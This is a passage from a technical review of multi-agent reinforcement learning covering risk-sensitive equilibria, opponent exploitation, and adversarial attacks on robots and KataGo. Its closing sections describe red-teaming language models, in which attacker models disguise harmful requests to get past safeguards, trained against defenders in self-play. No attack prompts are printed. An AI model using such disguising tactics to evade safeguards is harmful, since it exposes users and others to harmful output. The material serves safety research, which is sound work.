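Mazumdar and colleagues add a second departure from perfect maximising by giving each agent a small bonus, with weight $\epsilon$, for spreading its probability over several actions. Economists use such a bonus to model people who usually pick good actions but sometimes err. A **risk-averse quantal response equilibrium** is a set of policies in which no agent can raise the sum of its risk-adjusted value and its bonus by changing only its own policy.

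Risk aversion can also turn a zero-sum game into one that is not zero-sum, and proofs for zero-sum games then no longer apply. In matching pennies with $\tau = 1$, for example, a row agent that switches from an even mix to always playing heads lowers its own value by 0.43, while a column agent that keeps mixing evenly gains nothing.

### The agent's own randomness

Both objectives ignore the uncertainty an agent creates by randomising. Mazumdar and colleagues explain that this is necessary because Fiat and Papadimitriou showed in 2010 that agents averse to all randomness may have no equilibrium.

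Aversion to variance can leave a game with no stable pair of policies, as a modified version of matching pennies shows. The row agent wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, and it dislikes variance from any source. Mixing actions adds variance, so whatever the column agent does, some single action scores higher for the row agent than every mix. The column agent replies to a fixed action by mismatching it, the row agent then switches, and no pair of policies is stable. If the row agent instead averages over its own coin before measuring risk, it can play heads 40 per cent of the time and earn 0.2 on average whatever the column agent does. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that, with this convention, every finite game has a risk-averse equilibrium.

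The convention leaves out a risk that the agent bears. For the driver who overtakes 46 per cent of the time, the variance caused by the other car is 12, but the variance of the payoffs the driver receives is about 73, which is higher than if the driver always overtook. A passenger might reasonably prefer the variance of the payoffs as a measure of danger.

A single adversary can respond to the agent's whole mixed strategy, or the agent can face a separate adversary for each action. In the stag hunt with $\tau = 0.1$, an agent with separate adversaries switches from hare to stag when the partner's reliability passes 0.80. An agent with a single adversary hunts only hare below 0.70, hedges by mixing hare and stag between 0.70 and 0.86, and hunts only stag above 0.86. Both agents are more cautious than an ordinary one.

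### Why these equilibria can be computed

Risk-averse quantal response equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria if agents randomise enough. To prove this, Mazumdar and colleagues treat each agent's adversary as a player, which turns a two-player game into a four-player game. If the agents' risk aversion and randomisation satisfy a certain condition, the average policies in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game form a risk-averse equilibrium of the original, so no-regret learners can find one.

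Suppose that the bonus is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the logarithms of the agent's action probabilities, and that risk is entropic. The condition then works out as

$$(\tau_1\epsilon_1)(\tau_2\epsilon_2) \geq 1$$

The condition does not depend on the payoffs, so it applies to every two-player game with finitely many actions. It can still require a lot of randomness. In the stag hunt, if both agents have $\tau = 0.1$ and the same $\epsilon$, then $\epsilon$ would have to be 10. An agent with that bonus hunts stag only 54 per cent of the time, even when its partner is certain to join it. More risk-averse agents can randomise less, but they plan for something closer to the worst case. Either way, the equilibrium that is easy to compute may be far from any equilibrium of the original game.

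As evidence that such equilibria are realistic, Mazumdar and colleagues show that parameters in the tractable range reproduce people's average play to within 1 per cent in 13 small games from economics experiments. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has four adjustable parameters and each game has only two numbers to match, one probability for each player.

Randomising also helps agents that have to estimate payoffs from experience. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* proves that small errors in the estimates change these equilibria only slightly, whereas they can change a Nash equilibrium a lot. For example, if a partner hunts stag exactly 70 per cent of the time, an error of 0.01 in the estimated value of hare can switch a perfect maximiser from always hunting one animal to always hunting the other.

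### Risk from the road, the other driver and the unknown driver

For Markov games, Mazumdar and colleagues add a second adversary, which distorts the environment's transition probabilities. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) argues that a designer must separate environment risk from strategic risk, which it calls policy risk, because the environment's rules stay fixed while opponents' strategies change.

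In the merging example from the start of the report, pulling out is worth 3.7 on average when the other car makes room 90 per cent of the time. With $\tau = 0.1$, an adversary that can alter only the other driver's behaviour lowers this to 3.34. One that can alter only the chance of a slip or a slow start lowers it to 3.36, and the two together lower it to 2.98. If both adversaries have the same $\tau$, the result is identical to applying one penalty to all the uncertainty. Separate values of $\tau$ let the designer guard more heavily against errors in the less trustworthy estimate, which will often be that of the other driver, who may still be learning.

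Both adversaries start from a policy that the agent believes its partner follows, but an agent may not know which of several kinds of partner it has met. In *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022) model this uncertainty with types that each have their own reward function and policy. They calculate an agent's expected return for each combination of types, then take the conditional value at risk across the combinations.

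Measuring risk across partner types distinguishes situations that look the same in a single round. Suppose every possible partner hunts stag 80 per cent of the time. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 3 with any partner, so partner type adds no risk, and hunting stag is better than hunting hare. Now suppose that 80 per cent of partners always hunt stag and the rest never do. The average payoff is still 3, but the average over the worst quarter of partners is −3, and an agent that judges by that figure hunts hare. The difference matters in repeated play with the same partner, because losses with an unreliable partner average out over many rounds, but an agent paired with a partner who never hunts stag loses every time it hunts stag.

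Eriksson and colleagues tested risk-sensitive versions of several learning algorithms on 100 randomly generated two-player games. As expected, the risk-sensitive versions scored better on the risk measure and worse on average return. The sizes of the effects are not usable, because the table gives the best risk-sensitive method an average return of −4.21 but an average of 23.73 over the worst quarter of the distribution, and the worst quarter can't average more than the whole.

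### Judging a group with different attitudes to risk

Agents in the same game may differ in how much risk they accept, which makes it harder to judge an algorithm that trains them all. The usual measure takes the most that any agent could have gained in each episode by switching to its best response, and adds up these amounts across episodes. Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this measure favours the most risk-sensitive agent, whether that agent avoids risk or seeks it.

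The bias arises because entropic objectives depend heavily on rare, extreme episodes, which take many samples to learn about. In the bounds that Fei and Xu study, the gaps scale with

$$\Phi = \frac{e^{|\beta| H} - 1}{|\beta| H}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\beta$ measures how far the agent is from neutral. With ten steps, $\Phi$ is about 2,200 for an agent with $|\beta| = 1$ and 1.7 for one with $|\beta| = 0.1$. An algorithm can look nearly optimal with gaps on the larger scale, although the second agent could have done more than a thousand times better by that measure.

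Fei and Xu construct a game in which each agent's reward depends only on its own action. An algorithm still counts as nearly optimal in this game even if it makes every agent except the most risk-sensitive one choose the worse action in every episode. They correct this flaw in how researchers score algorithms by dividing each agent's gap by its own $\Phi$ before taking the largest. The flaw doesn't imply that risk-sensitive agents gain at the others' expense in every trained group.

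### Why caution increases cooperation in some games and reduces it in others

Two papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about how strategic risk aversion affects cooperation. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that it can increase cooperation, while *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) proves that it makes cooperation harder.

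Qu and colleagues study games in which agents share a reward but each pays for its own effort. Their first theorem covers games with continuous effort and a quadratic reward, and shows that the expected shared reward rises with risk aversion for as long as the equilibrium exists. In their example, two robots move an object to a target. Suppose that this takes a combined push of 30. Each robot loses half the square of the shortfall and half the square of its own push. Because the robots also randomise, each push has some variance $s$, and the average push in equilibrium is

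$$\frac{30}{3 - \tau s}$$

Qu and colleagues write $\tau\epsilon$ where this formula has $\tau s$, although they give the variance as $\epsilon/2$. The factor of two does not change the direction of the result.

Without risk aversion, each robot pushes 10. The pair would do best if each pushed 12, but each robot pushes less because it bears the whole burden of its own effort and shares the benefit. Risk aversion raises the push because a further shortfall adds more to the loss when the robots are already short. At $\tau s = 0.5$, each robot pushes 12 and its loss falls from 100 to 90, excluding a constant part due to noise. This improves the outcome by offsetting the robots' existing tendency to push too little, but too much risk aversion makes the outcome worse than none. As $\tau s$ approaches 1, the push approaches 15 and the loss rises to 112.5.

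The second theorem concerns **free-riding**, which Qu and colleagues define as a difference between the two agents' expected costs. In symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, this difference is at most $\delta$ at every equilibrium once $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, where $C$ depends on the game and on how much the agents randomise. Two agents that both do nothing are not free-riding by this definition, so the theorem does not guarantee that either agent makes much effort.

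In their example, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and an agent that contributes loses 0.4. With a randomising bonus of $\epsilon = 0.2$ and no risk aversion, the game has an equilibrium in which one agent contributes 88 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. At $\tau = 1$ only a symmetric equilibrium remains, and both agents contribute 61 per cent of the time. This is fairer but less efficient, since only one contributor is needed. The chance that somebody contributes falls from 91 to 85 per cent, and the average payoff drops from 0.69 to 0.60.

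The advantage of risk aversion appears when agents meet partners they did not train with. Two agents that learned to leave the work to someone else succeed only 35 per cent of the time. If ordinary agents meet partners drawn at random from the two roles, their average payoff is 0.57, slightly below the risk-averse agents' 0.60.

Ganguly and colleagues consider the stag hunt. They replace the average payoff of hunting stag with the average minus $\beta$ times its standard deviation, and prove that the agent then requires a more reliable partner. They call this a paradox, because a penalty meant to make cooperation robust makes it rarer. Their formula for the new threshold contains a mistake. If the ordinary threshold is $p^*$, setting the adjusted value of stag equal to the value of hare gives

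$$q = p^* + \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Ganguly and colleagues divide the last term by the difference between the best and worst payoffs for hunting stag, which is 10 here. This division is an error, because the difference multiplies both the average and the standard deviation and so cancels without it. For $\beta = 0.1$, their version moves the threshold from 0.70 to 0.705. Removing the division moves it to 0.74 instead, which strengthens their conclusion.

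The entropic formula produces both results. Each comparison is between an action with a certain payoff and one whose payoff depends on the partner. The last three columns give the partner's reliability at which the two actions are equally good, with $\tau = 0.1$ in the stag hunt and $\tau = 1$ in the contribution game. If the partner is less reliable than that, the agent prefers the action with the certain payoff.

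| Game | Certain | Depends on partner | Neutral | Risk-averse | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Hunt hare | Hunt stag | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| One contributor suffices | Contribute | Leave it to the partner | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

In both games, risk aversion makes the certain action attractive over a wider range. This reduces cooperation in the stag hunt, where the certain action is hunting hare, and increases it in the contribution game, where the certain action is contributing. A designer can predict the direction of this effect by identifying which action leaves the agent more exposed if its partner fails. Qu and colleagues warn that in some games risk aversion only makes agents more conservative and lowers performance.

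The effect in the stag hunt grows when both agents are cautious. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's belief model, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 lowers the share of pairs certain to hunt stag from 9 to 4 per cent and raises the share certain to hunt hare from 49 to 63 per cent. The risk-averse objective treats the partner's policy as fixed, so an agent that maximises it does not account for its own switch to hare teaching the partner to switch too. None of these penalties measures this agent-induced feedback.

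### A proposed remedy for the stag hunt

Ganguly and colleagues conclude that caution should be built into the learning rule rather than the objective. They want to prevent a few accidental failures by the partner from making an agent stop choosing stag in a stag hunt. Policy-gradient learners compare each reward with a baseline, and make the action they took more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

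Their algorithm, Robust Adaptive Trust-Region Learning (RATTL), keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner hunts stag. Whenever the agent has hunted stag, RATTL multiplies the difference between reward and baseline by

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + \beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

and it leaves the difference unchanged after hare. At $\beta = 1$ the multiplier lies between 0.8 and 1, and it is smallest when the partner is least predictable. Ganguly and colleagues present a theorem that this lowers the reliability the agent needs before it hunts stag.

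The claim fails if the baseline is the agent's current mean reward. Let $x$ be the agent's probability of hunting stag, $Q$ the average payoff from stag, and $h$ the payoff from hare. The baseline is then $b = xQ + (1-x)h$. Apart from the step size, the expected change in the agent's preference for stag is

$$x(1-x)\,[\,m(Q-b) - (h-b)\,] = x(1-x)\,(Q-h)\,[\,m(1-x) + x\,]$$

The last bracket is positive for any positive $m$, so the direction of learning depends only on whether stag yields more than hare. The multiplier changes how fast the agent learns but not the threshold, which stays at 0.70.

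RATTL's baseline is an average of stored past rewards, so it can lag behind the current mean and move the threshold. Suppose the agent has a baseline of 5 after a run of successful hunts, and the partner then becomes less reliable. With $\beta = 1$ and $\hat p = 0.7$, the agent keeps drifting towards stag as long as the partner's reliability is above 0.64. If a run of low rewards has instead brought the baseline down to 0, the partner's reliability must be above 0.74. This shift fades as the baseline catches up, but until then the agent's tolerance of an unreliable partner depends on its recent rewards, and in the first case it keeps moving towards an action that yields less reward than the alternative.

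The rest of the theory has similar problems. A table of predictions gives RATTL's threshold in the stag hunt as 0.58 at $\beta = 1$, but the formula it is supposed to come from gives 0.68. Another formula is meant to show cooperation collapsing once the agent's probability of hunting stag drops below the threshold, but in that formula the probability falls towards the threshold and never crosses it.

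Ganguly and colleagues also ran a small experiment with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method. They trained agents for 3,000 episodes, redrawing the opponent's strategy at random at every step. With $\beta = 1$, agents hunted stag more than 92 per cent of the time, even with noise added to the opponent's strategy. With $\beta = -1$, they did so about 10 per cent of the time. Ordinary PPO agents, without the added noise, settled on hunting stag about 63 per cent of the time.

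Inconsistent labels make these results hard to connect to the theory, in which a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. In the main experiment, Ganguly and colleagues call $\beta = 1$ risk-seeking, and it performs best. In a separate comparison, they call it risk-averse, as in the theory. There, the risk-averse agent's cooperation falls to about 0.5 when 40 per cent of its partner's behaviour is noise, while the neutral and risk-seeking agents stay above 0.9. They cite this comparison as evidence for the paradox about penalising returns, so $\beta$ may stand for a different mechanism in it.

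The opponent in the experiment does not learn, so the experiment also leaves out the problem that motivates the paper, in which two agents disturb each other's learning. Ganguly and colleagues do not state the payoffs they used. If these were the 5, 2 and −5 of their worked example, and the random strategies favoured neither action, hunting stag would earn 0 on average and hunting hare 2. An agent that hunted stag 92 per cent of the time would then be persistent but mistaken. The case for the paradox about risk-averse objectives is therefore stronger than the case for the proposed remedy.

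### Optimism as the opposite of risk aversion

A more direct way to make agents hunt stag is to reverse the sign of the risk term. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that this gives a mathematical basis to several older tricks for cooperative learning, such as reacting less to bad results than to good ones. The adversary becomes a helper that shifts behaviour in the agents' favour and pays a penalty for doing so:

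$$\max_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[u] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)\right\} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[e^{\beta u}\right]$$

The helper may alter the agent's own actions as well as the partner's. If it alters only the partner's, and $\beta$ equals the earlier $\tau$, the formula gives the risk-seeking column of the table above. An optimistic agent will hunt stag with a less reliable partner, but it will also leave the work to others more readily in the contribution game.

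Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid where the best position carried a penalty of 10 if a partner slipped. Ordinary learners mostly settled on a safer, less rewarding position, and optimistic learners on the best one. In a second task, two agents balanced a ball on a table. Over ten runs, the best optimistic version averaged 169.2 (standard deviation 1.6) and ordinary Q-learning averaged 167.1 (standard deviation 4.1), so the gain was small. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports a clear benefit in a one-step game, but notes that constantly seeking high rewards does not generally work best in longer and more complex tasks.

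The framework of Zhang and colleagues assumes that all agents receive the same reward, and optimism is more dangerous without that assumption. In the game with the two cars, a neutral driver overtakes as long as the other car does so less than 23 per cent of the time. An optimistic driver with $\beta = 0.02$ overtakes even if the other car does so up to 38 per cent of the time. If the other car overtakes 35 per cent of the time, the optimistic driver loses 4.5 on average by overtaking, but would earn 3.25 by staying in its lane.

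## Experiments in zero-sum games on exploiting opponents and being exploited

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects an agent against every opponent, but it may fail to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. To exploit them, the agent has to predict what the opponent will do and depart from equilibrium in response, which makes the agent exploitable by a better opponent.

### Predicting an opponent

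*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) sorts opponent-modelling methods into seven families. Three of them are enough to understand the experiments below: policy reconstruction, type-based reasoning and recursive reasoning.

Policy reconstruction estimates the opponent's policy from its past actions, as the move-counting method at the start of the report does. Better versions keep a separate count for each situation, but the number of counts grows quickly. A round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible outcomes, so an agent that considers the last five rounds needs 59,049 counts, most of which will stay empty for a long time. For poker, where the opponent's cards are hidden, Ganzfried and Sandholm proposed starting with an equilibrium strategy as the model and shifting it gradually towards the observed frequencies, so the agent initially expects a competent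 opponent instead of an arbitrary one.

Type-based reasoning needs less data. The agent starts with a list of the opponent's possible policies, called types, and updates the probability of each after every move. Suppose the list has two types. One plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and the other plays all three equally often. Each rock multiplies the odds on the rock-heavy type by 1.5, and any other move multiplies them by 0.75. If the agent starts with even odds and sees seven rocks in ten rounds, the probability of the rock-heavy type rises to 88 per cent.

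The agent can go wrong if the opponent's true policy is not on its list. Suppose the opponent chooses at random between rock and scissors and never plays paper. After 100 rounds with 50 of each, the agent assigns a probability of 99.7 per cent to the rock-heavy type. It therefore plays paper and breaks even, although rock would earn 0.5 a round. As Albrecht and Stone explain, these probabilities only compare the listed types with one another. A separate statistical test would reveal the mistake, because the chance of a rock-heavy player going 100 rounds without playing paper is less than one in a trillion. If the model fails such a test, the agent can fall back on a minimax strategy.

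Recursive reasoning simulates the opponent's own reasoning. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that expects rock plays paper, an agent that expects its opponent to reason this way plays scissors, and an agent that reasons one level deeper plays rock again. Each agent assumes that it reasons exactly one level deeper than its opponent. It therefore loses to an opponent that reasons one level deeper than it does. It also loses to one that reasons two levels less deeply, because the moves form a cycle. Albrecht and Stone cite a model fitted to human play in which people reason 1.5 levels deep on average, and experiments in which artificial agents gained little from reasoning more than two levels deep.

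### The price of acting on a prediction

Against the rock-heavy player, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 a round. When the model is right with probability $q$ and the opponent otherwise plays scissors, the average is

$$0.25q - (1-q)$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.8. A much smaller change than a complete switch also removes the profit. If the opponent shows scissors instead of rock in one round out of eight, paper only breaks even. Even against a player who never changes, it takes about 44 rounds before the expected profit from paper is two standard errors above zero.

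The agent can compromise by playing paper only some of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. With a weight of $w$ on paper, it gains $0.25w$ if the model is right and loses $w$ in the worst case. Lowering $w$ therefore reduces the worst-case loss only by reducing the gain in the same proportion.

A **restricted Nash response**, which Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced for poker in 2007, does better. The agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to play anything, and solves for an equilibrium of this modified game. The resulting strategy is an ordinary equilibrium strategy at $p = 0$ and a best response to the model at $p = 1$.

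| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend with a third of the weight on paper | 2/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 0.083 | −0.333 |
| Restricted Nash response | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.167 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |

The restricted response earns twice as much as the blend for the same exposure. It drops scissors, the worst move against a rock-heavy player, and keeps rock to guard against a switch to scissors. It is the best strategy for any $p$ between 2/3 and 8/9. At $p = 0.8$, it earns 0.067 a round, while always playing paper only breaks even.

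The same trade-off appears in Kuhn poker, in which two players each stake one chip, receive one card from a deck of jack, queen and king, and can bet one more chip. The second player's equilibrium strategy, which calls a bet with the queen a third of the time, wins 0.056 chips a hand on average. If the first player bets every king, never bluffs and otherwise plays normally, the second player can double its winnings to 0.111 chips a hand by folding every queen to a bet. But the second player loses 0.111 chips a hand if it does this against the best reply, which bluffs with every jack.

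In full two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that restricted responses were much harder to exploit than best responses to the same opponent models and still profited from the opponent's habits. In a later version, $p$ depends on how often the agent has seen the opponent in each situation, so the agent relies on the model only where it has data.

Safe exploitation has a stricter requirement, that the agent still earn at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that an agent can meet this requirement while deviating from equilibrium if the opponent makes mistakes that give an equilibrium player extra profit. The agent can then risk the average value of these "gifts", but not what it won by luck. Rock-paper-scissors offers no gifts because playing each move with equal probability earns zero on average against any opponent,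 so any attempt to exploit a player who favours rock puts the guarantee at risk. In their experiments on Kuhn poker, strategies that risked the value of their gifts earned more than strategies that only chose among equilibria. Against strong opponents that changed their play, every safe strategy did better than an unrestricted best response.

### Self-play, populations and leagues

An agent trained by self-play doesn't need to model a particular opponent, but if it trains only against its latest copy, it can cycle through the same strategies, like the two rock-paper-scissors learners at the start of the report. Each version then beats the one before it, but none is hard to beat. Idealised forms of self-play do converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Some researchers also expected that as players improved in games like Go, cycles would fade and stronger players would reliably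 beat weaker ones.

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues proposed in 2017, break the cycle by keeping the old policies. The method repeats three steps:

1. Play every policy in the pool against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Find an equilibrium of that payoff table, which gives a mixture of the policies.
3. Train a new policy to beat the mixture, and add it to the pool.

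If the process starts with rock, the first new policy is paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium of the two puts all its weight on paper, so the next policy is scissors. The equilibrium of all three plays each with equal probability, and no further policy can beat it. In a large game, reinforcement learning only approximates the best reply, so the process may stop because the learner failed to find a winning reply that exists.

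DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) trained a league of agents to play StarCraft II. The main agents trained against themselves and past versions of the league, while "exploiter" agents trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or the whole league, and didn't need to play well against any other opponent. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. This is strong evidence of skill against people, but those people hadn't trained for months against a frozen copy of AlphaStar, so the ranking doesn't show how well it would hold up against an opponent that had.

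In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) extended population training to vary the environment as well as the opponent. His method, MAESTRO, picks the combinations of opponent and environment in which the learner falls furthest short of the best possible performance. It considers the two together because choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately can miss the hardest combination.

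### Attacking simulated robots

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether agents trained by self-play are robust, by training opponents specifically to beat them. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim's policy, which turned the game into an ordinary Markov decision process for the attacker. They then trained the attacker with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

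In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, wins 47 per cent of the time. The attacker wins 86 per cent of the time without standing up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without touching it. Blockers that move at random or not at all win less than 1 per cent of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the attacker's success.

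Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, but it did worse against the normal blocker, which won 78 per cent of games, up from 47. On these figures, a runner would do better blinded if more than about 27 per cent of its opponents were this attacker. The runner's ability to see its opponent also gave the attacker a way to control it, whereas more information never hurts an ideal reasoner on average.

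The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the attackers learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. This worked well against one victim, but against two others the attackers did worse than normal opponents. Four-legged robots had fewer opponent joints to observe and were much less vulnerable than humanoids.

Retraining the runner against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner up. They saw some promise in this result, because the retrained runner was no longer so easy to confuse from a distance.

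### Attacking superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so greater skill might have removed the weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, measured in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, it was already much stronger than the best human players.

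In self-play, a program's search predicts the opponent's moves with the program's own policy, which is reasonable when the opponent is a copy. Wang and colleagues changed the attacker's search so that it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. To do this, they had to run a copy of KataGo but didn't need to see its weights. The attacker therefore had a good model of KataGo, while KataGo's search predicted the attacker's moves as if the attacker were another copy of KataGo.

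The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Trained with 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program at 4,096 search visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

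Amateurs can beat this attacker, although it beats a program that is stronger than any professional. Skill therefore did not predict who would win, even at superhuman level. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people used the attack against several other Go programs, so the weakness was not limited to one program.

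KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker then almost never won, but further training brought its win rate back to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had trouble recognising large rings.

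| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
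| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Most of the other attacks were variations on the ring, and these variations look alike to people. The defended programs learned to resist the versions they had encountered but did not learn the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

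The defences made attacks harder. More search also helped, though 10 million visits took over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and the 72 per cent figure comes from only 50 games. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. But a defender has to remove every weakness an attacker could use, and the newly trained attacker found one with less than 5 per cent of the compute that had gone into the defended program.

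Tseng and colleagues suggest that policy-space response oracles might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. They also mention DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego with a form of the regularisation described earlier. All of these attacks relied on a victim that had stopped learning, much like a product that a company releases unchanged after testing. Another option is to let the program keep learning while others attack it. This would make it a harder target, but others could then influence what it learns.

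### What a contest can measure

**Exploitability** is how far a policy's average result falls below the value of the game when it plays against the best possible reply. Nobody can compute the best reply in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. A trained attacker gives a lower bound, because the best reply does at least as well as the attacker. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and neither player starts with an advantage, an equilibrium strategy averages at least 0. The attacker that won 97.3 per cent of its games averaged 0.946, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.946 out of a possible 1.

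By the same measure, an attacker's win rate of 42 per cent doesn't show that the program is exploitable, since an equilibrium player could also lose that often. It still indicates a serious flaw if the attacker otherwise plays badly.

Failed attacks provide even less information. Against the program from the nine-round experiment, one attacker won 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and another won 42 per cent at 65,536. A tester with only the first attacker would have judged the program safe. Attackers trained against three intermediate versions of the program also did poorly, which made those versions seem robust, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

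An attacker that stops improving also weakens the defence that trains against it. *Keep on Going* (2025), a paper on humanoid robots, describes this as a "weak adversary dilemma" in which the robot becomes robust only to that attacker. It proposes rewarding the attacker directly for causing safety failures, as well as for lowering the robot's reward, so that the game is no longer zero-sum.

Testers can also search for situations in which an agent plays badly, instead of opponents that beat it. Samvelyan divided a simulated football pitch into 160 zones for the ball and looked for positions where a strong trained team did much worse than a reference policy would have. Such a search can find weaknesses that never come up in normal matches, but it can't prove that none remain.

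### Language models that attack and defend

Developers of language models face a similar contest with users who disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. They usually collect successful attacks and train the model to refuse them, which resembles training KataGo on known ring positions. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) instead used populations of attacking and defending models. Its method searches for a mixture of policies that neither side can exploit, as policy-space response oracles do.

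Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender answers the rewritten request, and another model judges the answer. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or refusing a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

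An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, whereas with self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent. Self-play also improved the defender on one set of disguised harmful requests. The original 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 74 per cent of these requests. Training against fixed attacks cut this to 51 per cent and self-play to 37 per cent, when both included extra training to preserve conversational quality. On another set of attacks, the two methods did equally well.

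In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), Natasha Jaques, one of the researchers, reported up to 95 per cent fewer harmful outputs with only 5 per cent more refusals. The 95 per cent figure matches the result for a Llama model on undisguised harmful requests, where harmful answers fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. The same model's rate fell from 68 to 21 per cent on disguised requests. The four ordinary models improved by 33 to 45 per cent when averaged over nine safety measures.

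Two projects from 2026 train the attacker and defender as separate models. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that giving one model opposite goals makes its updates conflict, so they train two models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against a diverse collection of defenders at once, after preliminary experiments with a single defender. Self-play made the defenders more robust in held-out tests.

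### Testing the safety guarantee

Liu and colleagues also prove that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The judge's score $r$ runs from −1 to 1, where negative scores mark unsafe answers and a refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If some prompt led to a negative average score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, so the policies would not be in equilibrium.

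The same argument shows what happens near an equilibrium. Suppose neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy. The defender's average score $J$ is then at least $-\varepsilon$, because refusing everything would score 0. The attacker can't push the score more than $\varepsilon$ below $J$, so for every prompt $y$,

$$r(y) \geq J - \varepsilon \geq -2\varepsilon$$

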